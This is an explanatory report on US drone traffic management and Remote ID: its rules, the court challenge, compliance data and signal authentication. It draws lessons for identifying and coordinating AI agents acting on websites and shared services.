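# Lessons from drone traffic management for identifying and coordinating AI agents

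## What is drone traffic management, and why compare it with AI agents?

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management, or UTM, is a set of automated services that coordinate drone flights at low altitude. Private firms run most of these services under rules set by an aviation regulator. NASA began work on the idea in 2013 and developed it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The European Union calls its version U-space, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, has published a framework to harmonise such systems across countries.

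Alongside UTM, regulators have had to work out how anyone on the ground can find out who is flying a drone. AI agents now raise similar versions of both problems. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as placing an order or changing a file, with little step-by-step human direction. Website owners often cannot tell who sent an agent, and agents working for different people can act on the same account, stock of goods or piece of code at the same time.

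### Why air traffic control does not stretch to drones

Kopardekar originated UTM at NASA as an alternative to conventional air traffic control, which he describes in *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations* as management by permission. One to three controllers manage each sector of airspace. Only they know where every aircraft in the sector is and which constraints apply there, from storms to VIP flights, so pilots need their approval to turn, climb or slow down. This makes one authority, with complete information, responsible for safety, but it limits traffic to what the controllers on duty can follow. On the long-distance part of a flight, they must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and each sector is limited to about 18 aircraft, plus or minus three.

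Counting aircraft is a crude way to measure a controller's workload, because 18 aircraft in line on one route make different demands from a smaller number that converge while climbing and descending. Kopardekar and other researchers therefore looked for a better measure. In their largest study, they replayed half-hour samples of real traffic and collected 6,480 data points from controllers and supervisors at four control centres. At best, a model derived from 52 variables accounted for 84% of the variation in workload, against 63% for the aircraft count alone in the same situation; at worst, the figures were 32% and 13%. In a later simulation, such measures would have raised the number of aircraft allowed in a sector in many situations and lowered it in some. Gains of that size help with staffing and drawing sector boundaries, but they do not let one controller handle a hundred times as many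 aircraft.

Drones threatened an increase on something like that scale. In its concept of operations for UTM, the FAA (2020) wrote that daily drone flights could reach the millions, and that the existing system could not grow to serve them at reasonable cost. Kopardekar reports about 84,000 conventional flights a day in the United States in 2023, and cites FAA estimates of 1.82 million recreational and 951,000 commercial small drones for 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts flights and the others count drones, which need traffic management only when they fly. Delivery, one of the uses expected to produce the most flights, made up only 0.07% of the commercial market in 2024. The case for UTM has always rested on forecasts, above all of flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the drone travels farther than its pilot can see.

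Small drones are also hard to manage because they fly mostly below 400 feet, where controllers do not serve them even near airports. In uncontrolled airspace, pilots of crewed aircraft keep apart mainly by looking out of the window and following common rules. A drone on a BVLOS flight has nobody aboard to look out, so UTM had to use data exchange to replace what pilots see for themselves, as well as some of what controllers do elsewhere.

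### How NASA and the FAA arrived at UTM

Kopardekar started on the problem in 2013, and Amazon's promise later that year of fleets of parcel-carrying drones made it urgent, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. NASA presented the concept to industry at a workshop in 2014. In that version, third-party managers would each have run a piece of airspace delegated by the government. The FAA rejected this and, after a NASA convention in 2015, specified that it would keep managing the airspace itself and that private firms would support the operators flying in it. NASA revised its research to match, and in 2016 the two agencies formed a joint team to develop the system.

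NASA tested UTM in four stages of increasing difficulty, from sparse traffic over remote land to flights over Reno, Nevada, and Corpus Christi, Texas, in 2019. In questionnaires and debriefings, operators said the system helped them keep track of one another. This is evidence that the design could work with a handful of cooperating participants, but such trials could not show how it would perform with thousands of flights or with people unwilling to cooperate. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to speed up work on UTM and asked for an implementation plan. The version of the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Implementation Plan* (2023) sent to Congress is dated July 2023, more than three years after the first draft.

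This arrangement divides the work mainly between drone operators and service suppliers. A drone operator is the person or organisation responsible for managing a drone operation overall. The remote pilot, who is responsible for the safety of each flight, may be the same person. A service supplier is a firm that provides UTM services to operators, and an operator with the means to do so may act as its own supplier.

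Before a flight, the FAA publishes airspace constraints, such as closed areas, and the operator plans a route within them. The operator's supplier sends the plan over the internet to other suppliers with customers nearby and tells the operator what other flights are planned there. The operators resolve any overlap among themselves. The FAA can access the data when it needs to, but it does not approve each manoeuvre, and nobody talks to a controller by radio. Kopardekar describes this as a change from management by permission to "management by exception", in which the authority tells operators where they may not go and leaves the rest to them. The FAA also expected commercial competition to produce the services faster than a public programme would, and at less cost to the government.

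### Registration, identification, permission and coordination

Discussions of drone rules often run together four functions that do different work.

Registration puts an owner's or operator's name on record. The FAA began requiring it of drone operators in 2015, with heavy penalties for those who didn't comply. The requirement did little about the drones that were then disrupting runways and hovering over baseball stadiums. *The approach to drone regulation that will change air space management*, an essay from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, explains that officials hundreds of feet below a drone had no practical way to trace it to its pilot. Nothing they could observe led them to the right name in the register.

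The FAA's Remote ID rule, issued in 2021, fills that gap by requiring drones to transmit an identifier while flying, along with their position and the position of their operator or take-off point. An officer who receives the signal can look up the identifier. The signal does not establish that the drone is allowed to be there, and it is most useful to the police when a drone is flying where it isn't allowed.

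Permission to fly covers one operator in one piece of airspace. In the United States, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) handles much of this permitting. LAANC gives drone pilots near-instant permission, through approved private firms, to enter controlled airspace around airports, up to altitudes that the FAA has approved in advance. It went into prototype testing in October 2017 and covered about 600 airports by early 2020. This permission does not reserve the airspace, so several pilots can hold it for the same place at the same time.

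Coordination between flights handles that remaining case. Operators, through their suppliers, compare planned flights and change those that would bring two drones too close together. This can work when bystanders can't identify either operator, but it fails if one of them never shares a plan, even if that operator's drone is properly registered.

Part of the confusion comes from the architecture, because the FAA's concept lists Remote ID, airspace authorisation and flight-plan sharing side by side as services that the same supplier may offer. These are separate functions, and a supplier that does one of them well has not necessarily done the others.

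### AI agents and the spaces they share

Most automated programs that visit websites are not agents. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, divides AI-driven traffic into three categories in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026): training crawlers, which collect text and data in bulk to build models; scrapers, which fetch fresh information for an AI product's answers; and agents, which navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and is usually distinct from the company that supplies the agent.

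AI agents act in shared spaces, much as drones fly in shared low-altitude airspace. These spaces include public websites, online marketplaces, payment systems, and code repositories, where programmers store software and change it together. HUMAN Security found that in 2025, 77% of agent activity on its customers' sites took place on product and search pages, about 9% on account pages, 5% on login steps, and 2.3% at checkout. Agents also use some services without visiting a web page. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that agents send 70% of the commands used to draw data from the payments company Stripe through its programming interface.

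Estimates of agent traffic vary greatly, mainly because they count different things. In the Cloudflare blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announced that agent traffic had crossed a historic threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. Cloudflare carries traffic for over a fifth of the web, so its sample is good, but the figure includes every kind of bot, even crawlers that have been around for decades. As Osmonbekov noted, no single company sees the whole web. There is also no standard way to measure bots in general, let alone agents.

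Counts of agents alone are far lower. HUMAN Security put agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after their traffic had grown 7,851% in a year from almost nothing, and AI-driven traffic is only part of all traffic. The most direct recent measurement is *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), which covers 9.8 million visitors over 30 days in the autumn of 2026 to sites using Packer's detection service. Agents made up 0.2% of these visitors and other bots 44%. The service was two months old, had a few dozen customers, and detects only agents that drive a real web browser, so it misses those that work through programming interfaces. Still, Packer had a commercial reason to find more agents, which makes the low number easier to believe.

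HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) recorded a 27% rise in AI agent traffic in August 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026), which covers a later edition of the same series, reports that by October the volume was roughly eight times that of August. Most of the increase followed the September launch of Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can browse, book and buy. It is unclear whether the growth will last, and Packer is openly sceptical. Much like drones when NASA began work on managing their traffic, agents are few but multiplying fast, and plans for them depend on that growth continuing.

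### How far the comparison goes

Drones and AI agents are both used by many people for many different purposes. Rijo reports that, according to Meta, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by October 2026. Their purposes vary as widely as those of drone operators, who inspect railway lines, film weddings and search for missing people. These purposes are hard to tell from outside. HUMAN Security points out that an agent that moves quickly through a shop's products and checks out may be someone's shopping assistant or part of a fraud, and that it behaves the same way on the page in both cases. No one watches each step, either. A principal who asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon does not approve every click, just as a company with a fleet of delivery drones does not steer each one by hand.

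Drones and AI agents are most alike in the position they put third parties in. An airport manager who sees a drone over the runway and a shopkeeper whose site an agent is emptying of stock both face a machine whose owner they cannot identify. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by Arkose Labs, another seller of bot defences, that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September 2026 carried no verified disclosure of identity.

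Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), of Johns Hopkins University and the Center for AI Safety, already advocate registering AI agents much as vehicles are registered. They compare an agent identifier to a licence plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace a responsible person through a registry. The Center for Growth and Opportunity makes the same comparison for Remote ID. Hadfield and colleagues draw on cars and passports but not on drone regulation, which is the closer precedent because it tried to attach identifiers to cheap machines that were already in circulation and whose operators could be anywhere nearby.

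Drones and AI agents also differ, in some ways greatly. The FAA's definition of an operator points to one responsible party per operation. With an agent, responsibility may be split between the principal who set the task and the company that built and runs the software. There are few such companies, and two of them, Meta and OpenAI, together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw in October 2026. A program can also run as a thousand copies at once, while a drone is in one place at a time. Finally, the FAA has legal authority over all US airspace, while each website's owner sets the terms only for that site.

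A drone measure therefore carries over to agents only if the conditions that made it work for drones also hold for agents, however similar the two seem. Checking this means finding out whether the measure worked once regulators put it into service, what it depended on, and whether agents meet the same conditions. LAANC, for example, can grant permission within seconds because a single regulator has fixed the permitted altitudes beforehand. A similar service for agents would need someone with the authority to set limits in advance across many sites, or site owners who agree on common limits.

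## How does Remote ID identify a drone, and can the signal be trusted?

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which became Part 89 of the US federal aviation regulations, generally requires drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to broadcast Remote ID. The rule took effect for manufacturers in September 2022 and for operators a year later. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. The rule does not require proof that the signal came from the drone it describes.

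Crewed aircraft already broadcast their positions through ADS-B Out. The FAA barred most drones from using it because so many extra transmitters could saturate its frequencies and stop ground receivers from tracking crewed aircraft. Remote ID instead uses unlicensed frequencies that ordinary phones can receive, which in practice means Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

### What a drone has to broadcast

A drone with built-in Remote ID sends eight pieces of information. Five describe the drone: its identifier, its latitude and longitude, its altitude, its velocity, and whether it is in an emergency, such as running out of battery. Two more are the latitude and longitude of the control station (the device the operator uses to fly the drone) and its altitude. The last is the time of the position measurement.

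The FAA also sets accuracy limits for these figures. The horizontal positions of the drone and the control station must be accurate to within 100 feet, with 95% probability. The drone's altitude must be accurate to within 150 feet, and the control station's to within 15 feet. The FAA wanted the control station's altitude so that officers could find an operator standing on a roof, and it chose a limit compatible with the accuracy that US mobile networks must achieve when they locate an emergency caller. A later FAA policy statement described one acceptable way for manufacturers to meet the 15-foot limit.

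The drone must send at least one message every second, and must send each position within one second of measuring it, so even a receiver that catches every message may show a position up to two seconds old. A drone flying at 30 miles an hour covers 88 feet in that time, almost as much as the permitted position error. This is accurate enough to lead an officer to a lone operator in a field, but in a crowded park, many people may be within a 100-foot radius.

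### Three ways to comply

Manufacturers must build Remote ID into most new drones. Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a broadcast module or fly without a signal at a site the FAA has approved for the purpose.

| | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module | Approved flying site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number | None |
| Operator's location | Control station, updated during the flight | Take-off point | None |
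| Emergency status | Yes | No | No |
| Check before take-off | Drone cannot take off unless it is broadcasting | Operator must make sure the module works | None |
| Limits on the flight | No extra limits | Operator must keep the drone in sight | Operator must keep the drone in sight and stay within the site |

If the signal from a drone or module fails during flight, the operator must land as soon as practicable. Modules give weaker information about where the operator is because they broadcast the take-off point instead. If an operator launches from a car park and then walks up a hill, the module still broadcasts the car park's location. The FAA acknowledged that a phone app may not be able to distinguish a take-off point from the live location of a control station, although the app could infer the difference from the missing emergency status, which modules do not broadcast.

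Only educational institutions and community organisations that the FAA recognises, such as model aircraft clubs, can apply for an approved flying site. Approval lasts four years and can be renewed. Homeowners and local parks cannot apply, so a hobbyist with an old drone and no club nearby has to buy a module.

### From the drone to the registration database

Suppose someone sees a drone hovering over a school playground. The manufacturer gave the drone a serial number in a standard format as its identifier and declared to the FAA that the drone complied with the Remote ID rule. The owner then entered that number in the drone's registration, along with a name and contact details.

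In flight, the drone typically gets its own position from GPS and the operator's position from the phone or tablet that controls it. It broadcasts both positions and its serial number to every receiver in range. *Brennan v. Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), a federal appeals court's opinion on the rule, takes that range to be about one mile. The broadcast is one-way, so the drone does not learn who has received it.

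A bystander with the right phone app can see a drone's serial number and the positions of the drone and its operator, even without an internet connection. No name appears, and for most small drones the bystander can't look one up, because the public part of the FAA's register shows only the owner's country, state, city and postal code, and how many drones the owner has registered. The FAA will not routinely name an individual owner to a member of the public who has only a serial number. It may do so for someone who supplies the registration number, but drones do not broadcast that number, and people can read it on the outside of the drone only from close up. If an owner uses the conventional aircraft register instead, the FAA makes the owner's name and street address public.

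Police can receive the broadcast like anyone else, but finding the owner requires matching the drone's serial number to a registration record. When the court ruled in July 2022, only the FAA could do this, and it could share the result with police only when necessary and relevant to its own enforcement. To give police wider access, the FAA would have had to take public comment and then amend its published notice on how these records are used. A match identifies only the registered owner, who may have lent the drone to someone else.

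Remote ID keeps the operator's name from the public but reveals the operator's location. Many commenters on the proposed rule objected to this, and some described threats and assaults by people angry about drones. They wanted the FAA to encrypt the location so that only the authorities could read it. A federal advisory committee had recommended giving the public only the identifier.

The FAA rejected encryption. Its response to concerns about operators' safety was weak. It pointed to existing laws against assault and interfering with aircraft, and suggested that operators fly from a secure place if necessary. It argued more convincingly that emergency workers without the right decryption key couldn't find an operator whose drone was in their way. Managing the keys could also have required drones and receivers to connect to the internet.

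Operators of drones with built-in Remote ID may also protect their privacy by broadcasting a session ID instead of the drone's serial number. The FAA and the police can trace a session ID to the serial number, but the public cannot. A serial number stays the same from flight to flight, so anyone who collected the broadcasts of a delivery company's drones could work out where the company had been flying, which might be useful to a rival.

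The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to restrict session IDs to individuals. It argued that they would do nothing to stop the government from tracking people, but would prevent the public from following a company's drones across several flights. Airlines for America, a trade group, opposed session IDs altogether, arguing that operators who feel anonymous may fly less safely. The FAA decided that session IDs and serial numbers were equally acceptable, but in 2021 it had no one to issue session IDs. It had planned to give that job to private firms running an internet-based version of Remote ID, but it dropped that version in the same rule. It promised to find another way to issue them and to consult the public first.

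### Why the FAA dropped network Remote ID

Broadcast Remote ID sends data by local radio to anyone in range. Network Remote ID sends the same data over the internet to a service provider, which can pass it on to people anywhere. In December 2019, the FAA proposed that most drones do both. Drones in a simpler category, intended mainly for those already in use, would have used only the network and stayed within 400 feet of the operator. Private firms would have collected the data at no cost to the government, under contracts modelled on LAANC, and kept it for six months.

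The network would have let an official follow a drone from an office over existing mobile networks, without placing a radio receiver near it. Providers could have given the police more information than the public got, along with stronger checks on who was sending it. The FAA also saw the network as a building block for UTM, since drones would already have been reporting their positions to private service firms.

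The FAA received about 53,000 comments on the proposal, many of them hostile to the network requirement. The most basic objection concerned coverage. Large parts of the rural United States have poor mobile service or none, and these are often the safest places to fly because few people are below and few aircraft above. Mobile operators also aim their antennas at users on the ground, so a drone may get a poor connection even where coverage is good. The FAA had proposed to let some drones fly without a connection in such places as long as they were broadcasting. Commenters replied that if a broadcast was adequate there, it should be adequate elsewhere.

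Commenters also complained about cost. Several put the price of adding a drone to a mobile data plan at $30 to $70 a month, before any subscription to a service provider. One drone services company expected its mobile bills to rise by $360 to $500 a month. Broadcasting, by contrast, requires at most a one-time purchase of equipment.

Others objected to private firms holding months of location records, which someone might steal, sell or hand to the government without good cause. Emergency services worried about relying on a central system because a cyberattack on the providers could ground drones across the country, including their own.

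The FAA might have answered some of these objections by making the network optional where coverage was poor, but it also ran into other problems. In early 2020 it convened a group of prospective service providers, who found that they would need technical specifications for exchanging data with drones that manufacturers had not yet designed. The FAA conceded that it had not foreseen many of the problems. Meanwhile, some police agencies had told it that a broadcast would be enough for the time being.

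The final rule required only the broadcast. The FAA estimated the rule's net cost over ten years at $227 million, about 60% less than its $582 million estimate for the proposal (both at a 3% discount rate). Part of the reduction came from letting owners add modules to their existing drones.

Broadcasting was a reasonable choice for the flights that were routine in 2021. An operator had to keep the drone in sight, so a signal with a range of about a mile would normally reach anyone with a reason to look for the operator. Broadcasting is harder to justify for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator may be many miles from anyone the drone disturbs. Amazon Prime Air, Verizon and others also warned that terrain and radio interference would limit the broadcast's range.

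AIAA's *FAA UAS Rules Excludes Network Remote ID* (2021) reported a complaint from the Small UAV Coalition, an industry group that supported network Remote ID, that the FAA had missed an opportunity by leaving it out. Some companies argued that the omission created privacy problems, because a broadcast gives everyone in range the same information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was concerned instead with the privacy of people on the ground. EPIC's *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021) recounts that the group had urged the FAA to make every drone identify itself to the public in real time, so that people could find out about the drones above them. Any rule that does this exposes operators, and the FAA favored the people on the ground.

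The FAA let firms build networks but did not let operators use one in place of the broadcast. It described the broadcast-only rule as a first step. Its August 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, lists Part 89 among the regulations it would affect.

### Why a Remote ID signal can be false

Network providers could have checked which device was connecting to them, but a phone that picks up a plain radio broadcast has no standard way to check which device sent it. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz) explains that a sender can put any claim the format allows into a Remote ID message. The message might come from the drone it names, or from a laptop or phone elsewhere in range. An observer also cannot confirm that the drone named in the message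 is the one visible overhead.

A false signal could make an app show a drone where there is none, or attach one owner's serial number to someone else's flight. Part 89 requires manufacturers to make Remote ID equipment resistant to tampering, which makes it harder for owners to alter or disable their own drones' signals but has no effect on other transmitters.

The gap also weakens one of the FAA's main arguments for the rule. Many commenters pointed out that criminals would not comply. The FAA answered that a drone without a signal would stand out from the compliant ones, so the police could concentrate on it. This argument works for drones that send nothing, but a drone that sends a plausible false identity looks compliant, and the police may give it less attention than an unidentified one.

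### How DRIP adds proof to the signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has designed a remedy called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). Among the numbered documents that describe it, RFC 9153 covers the requirements, RFC 9374 the identifiers and RFC 9434 the architecture. RFC 9575, the 2024 standard by Wiethuechter and colleagues, defines the signed messages.

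Under DRIP, each drone has a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine. Some AI agents sign their web requests on the same principle. DRIP derives the drone's identifier from its public key, so a receiver can confirm that the two belong together. An impostor can copy the identifier but cannot produce valid signatures without the private key.

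The receiver also has to verify that the identifier is registered. When an operator registers a drone's identifier and public key, the registry signs an endorsement of them. A higher authority endorses the registry, and so on up to a body that receivers already trust, such as a national aviation authority. The drone broadcasts the whole chain of endorsements in flight, and the receiver checks each link.

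A valid chain shows that somebody registered the identifier, but anyone could record the chain and broadcast it from another device. The drone must therefore also prove that it has the private key by signing something new and unpredictable, such as a message containing its current position. Each signed item has a start and end time, which Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest setting about two minutes apart, so that a recording soon becomes useless. The receiver then compares the signed content with other evidence, such as whether there is a drone near the reported position.

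None of this requires the observer to be online. The receiver stores the top authorities' public keys in advance and gets the others from endorsements that the drone broadcasts. If a key is missing, the receiver saves the message and checks it once it can look up the key. The existing industry standard for Remote ID, ASTM F3411, reserved space for authentication data, but the checking service it described relied heavily on the observer having an internet connection.

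Bluetooth 4, the oldest radio format that Remote ID uses, carries only 25 bytes of data at a time, so the drone has to split each signed authentication message into small pages and send them one by one. Losing a single page would normally make the whole message unusable, so DRIP adds spare data that lets the receiver reconstruct one lost page.

Checking a broadcast's signatures can have more outcomes than pass or fail. Wiethuechter and colleagues define nine states that an app could show in different colours, including green for verified, yellow for unverifiable and purple for conflicting. An app that lacks a key might be unable to verify a genuine drone, so it would be a mistake to treat an unverifiable drone as an impostor.

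DRIP also cannot establish that a signed message is true. If a registered drone has a faulty GPS receiver, or its operator has managed to alter its position data, it would send false positions with valid signatures. The signature does link the message to a registered identity, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

It is unclear whether any manufacturer has adopted DRIP. The IETF cannot compel anyone to use its standards. Part 89, the US rule, does not require drones to sign their messages, so a manufacturer can comply with a signal that nobody can authenticate.

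### The privacy challenge in court

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the Remote ID rule. He argued that the rule amounted to constant tracking without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A three-judge panel unanimously rejected the petition on July 29, 2022.

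Brennan challenged the rule as a whole rather than a particular use of it, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in all circumstances. Examples of possible abuse could not meet that standard. Pillard, who wrote the opinion, found it "hard to see what could be private about flying a drone" outdoors. A drone in the air is visible to anyone who looks up, and the rule does not apply to flights indoors or inside netted enclosures.

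Brennan relied on two Supreme Court cases that treated tracking people in public as a search. In one, the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations, and in the other it had followed a car by GPS for 28 days. Pillard contrasted these with drone flights, which are short and occasional. An FAA survey of more than 15,400 operators found that recreational pilots averaged seven flights a month, totalling about 94 minutes. A few brief records of where someone flew a drone reveal far less about their life than months of phone data.

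Pillard also stressed that the rule requires drones to carry the equipment but does not direct the police to monitor anyone. The messages contain no names, and the law restricted access to the register. Only people within range could follow a drone's broadcasts, and the FAA had no plans to collect or store the data.

These last points depend on the FAA's decision to abandon the network version of Remote ID. Under the 2019 proposal, private firms would have kept six months of flight records for the agency to consult. Pillard cited the end of that plan as a reason to doubt that Remote ID would lead to extended surveillance. The court did not rule on the network version, but the same reasoning would have supported it less well.

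The court also rejected Brennan's procedural complaints. He objected, for example, that the FAA had met privately with the prospective network providers. The court replied that those meetings concerned a system that Brennan had opposed and the FAA had not adopted.

An operator could still challenge the use of Remote ID in a specific case, perhaps because it revealed activity in a secluded back garden or because the police had used it to follow that operator continuously. The court did not rule on the government's argument that an exception to the warrant requirement would cover such uses. Pillard accepted that government collection of drone data might one day violate a pilot's privacy, but found no evidence that this had happened to Brennan or was about to. The FAA had already acknowledged in 2021 that members of the public could build systems to track drones and compile their flights. A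 network of receivers would overcome the one-mile limit that the court found reassuring, without any change to the rule.

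## Did the Remote ID mandate work?

The Remote ID mandate only partly worked. In April 2025, a year after enforcement began, about 40% of US drone registrations listed Remote ID equipment. Local police knew little about the signals at first, and an officer who received one could wait two days to learn the owner's name. The FAA has since built a faster lookup tool, but there is little public evidence that broadcasts have led police to people flying illegally.

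### From deadline to enforcement

The FAA published the Remote ID rule in January 2021, then relaxed enforcement of both deadlines. It allowed itself to overlook manufacturers' violations for three months after their deadline of September 16, 2022, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Days before the operators' deadline of September 16, 2023, the FAA conceded that many might find compliance "difficult or impossible" and announced similar leniency until March 16, 2024.

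Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, attribute the second delay to broadcast modules being hard to buy and to the FAA's backlog of applications for approved flying sites. An owner of an older drone might therefore have had no legal way to fly it. The researchers warned that the delay could encourage operators to put off buying equipment.

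After March 2024, operators who ignored the rule risked fines and the loss of their pilot certificates, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Ends Discretionary Enforcement Policy on Drone Remote Identification*. But the penalties the FAA has publicised are mostly for other conduct. That August, the FAA (2024) announced that it had proposed $341,413 in civil penalties against 27 people over a period that began in October 2022 and mostly predated Remote ID enforcement. In February, the FAA (2026) reported fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. Other examples included flights over crowds, near a Super Bowl stadium and in restricted airspace around Mar-a-Lago. None of the examples was for a missing signal alone, so someone flying an unequipped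 drone over an empty field had little reason to expect a fine.

DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that in all 18 fines, the pilot had no commercial certificate and had not registered the drone. A Remote ID signal could have shown police where the pilot was, but they would not have found the pilot's name in the FAA's register.

The FAA has become stricter in 2026. Until January, its staff could settle many cases without a penalty if a careless operator was willing and able to follow the rules. A bulletin that month, which followed an executive order by President Trump, required legal action when a drone endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or helps someone commit another crime.

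In April, the FAA announced DETER, a faster way to settle cases (Federal Register, 2026). Individuals with a first violation can get a reduced fine or a shorter suspension if they waive their right to appeal and settle within ten days. The FAA decides where and when to offer this, starting with places where it expects many drones. Both measures make penalties for dangerous flights more likely. They may matter less to an operator whose only offence is a missing signal, since the bulletin does not mandate action for that alone.

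### How many drones have Remote ID

Wallace and colleagues obtained the FAA's registration figures for mid-April 2025. The Part 107 rules cover most commercial flights by small drones.

| | Part 107 (commercial) | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 415,095 | 456,169 |
| Registrations that listed Remote ID | 207,665 (50.03%) | 139,166 (30.51%) |
| Of these, built-in Remote ID | 81.26% | 76.18% |
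| Of these, add-on module | 18.74% | 23.82% |

These figures exclude unregistered drones, which could be the majority. SkySafe's *Drone Manufacturers Fail FAA Remote ID Requirements* (2024), citing the FAA, reports more than 1 million registered drones and nearly 3.5 million in use. Many of the unregistered drones may be legal, because hobbyists don't have to register drones that weigh 250 grams or less. But owners who skip required registration seem unlikely to be more careful about Remote ID.

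The figures may also miss some drones that broadcast, because a drone with built-in Remote ID can send its signal even if its owner has not added its serial number to the register. Some of the 60% of registrations without Remote ID may belong to such drones. The 40% is therefore a better guide to how many registered drones police could trace from a signal than to how many drones send one.

No newer figures for the share of drones with Remote ID appear to be public. By November 2025, commercial registrations had risen to 453,635 and recreational registrations had fallen to 371,334, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, but these totals do not show how many drones had Remote ID.

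### Manufacturers and crop drones

Manufacturers certify their own drones. SkySafe examined the Remote ID software of several brands just before the March 2024 deadline to check whether the drones did what their makers had declared. It recorded the drones' signals under controlled conditions and compared them with broadcasts that its national sensor network had received. SkySafe sells drone tracking and benefits from accurate data, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to manufacturers that don't send it.

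Skydio, a US manufacturer, passed. DJI, the Chinese market leader, had a fairly sound system, but its drones reported altitude and the operator's location inconsistently. In February 2024, DJI had also stopped its Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro from broadcasting when they carried their standard batteries, which kept them under 250 grams. Flying them without broadcasting was legal for hobbyists but not for commercial pilots. DJI replied that its declaration to the FAA had only ever covered these models with a heavier battery.

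SkySafe found worse problems at other companies. Over 30 days, 43% of the Parrot drones its network detected sent identifiers in the wrong format, which Parrot had carried over from an older French standard. Half of the Autel drones sent a factory serial number instead of a compliant one. The software that caused this also reported height as a negative number, so a climbing drone would appear to descend. A quarter of Autel's drones had the letter O in their serial numbers, which the standard forbids. When a SkySafe employee tried to register one of these drones, the FAA's website rejected the number, and the agency's support staff said to ask Autel. Some older Parrot and Autel models let pilots turn off the broadcast.

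SkySafe detected no signal from an EXO drone on the FAA's list of declared models. It also found no built-in Remote ID in SwellPro's drones. Yuneec had dropped its plans for built-in equipment and approved add-on modules instead. Manufacturers may have fixed some of these faults since, because they can change much of Remote ID through software updates.

Rupprecht Law, which specialises in drone regulation, found that owners of crop-spraying drones without built-in Remote ID almost never registered an add-on module. In December 2025, the attorney Jonathan Rupprecht checked 7,459 registrations of drones made by DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos, the four manufacturers he deals with most. He checked only the conventional aircraft register, where owners typically record drones heavier than 55 pounds.

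Rupprecht compared the start of each serial number with the codes that manufacturers had declared to the FAA. In 4,630 cases, the number did not match a drone with built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those matched a module. About 62% of the registrations therefore appeared not to comply. This is much worse than nationally, where modules account for about a fifth of all registrations that list Remote ID.

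Rupprecht published his spreadsheet and invited corrections. He has a professional interest in the subject, and argues that manufacturers who pay to comply are at a disadvantage to those who don't. His check cannot show whether a particular drone is broadcasting. He suspects that many owners register the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number. If so, a drone might broadcast correctly and police might still find nothing when they look up its identifier. He wants the FAA to check for Remote ID before it approves a model for crop spraying, which would be easier than correcting thousands of registrations afterwards.

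### What fixed receivers picked up

Besides collecting registration figures, Wallace and colleagues recorded broadcasts from drones in flight. The FAA funded their study, A50, through ASSURE, a research alliance of universities. The study used seven fixed receivers in Indianapolis, Fishers, Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana, and Daytona Beach, Florida. Pierce Aerospace, an Indiana company that sells Remote ID equipment, built and ran the receivers, which picked up 6,311 flights between November 2023 and November 2024.

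Remote ID messages do not mark where one flight ends and the next begins, so the researchers counted detections at least 20 minutes apart as separate flights. This avoided counting a quick battery change as a new flight. They reported 3,216 drones, but that total counts each drone once for every month it appeared. They found 1,488 unique serial numbers.

The five sites do not represent the country. Four are in one state, and the researchers chose the sites partly for convenience, after access restrictions and legal hurdles kept them away from the large hub airports they most wanted to study. Monthly totals also depended partly on when each receiver was working.

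Two-thirds of the messages came from within 1 mile of a receiver, and more than 99.5% from within 10 miles. This broadly fits the one-mile range that the appeals court assumed in 2022, but the researchers did not test how far the signals can travel by flying a drone at known distances, so the pattern may partly reflect where people chose to fly. Pierce Aerospace estimated the range at about 3 nautical miles in urban and suburban areas and 7 in the countryside. The FAA's rule sets no minimum range or transmitting power, and the researchers noticed wide differences between manufacturers.

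At these ranges, continuous coverage of a city could take many receivers. There is no shared national network, although private companies such as SkySafe run their own. If no receiver is in range, the broadcast leaves no record for investigators.

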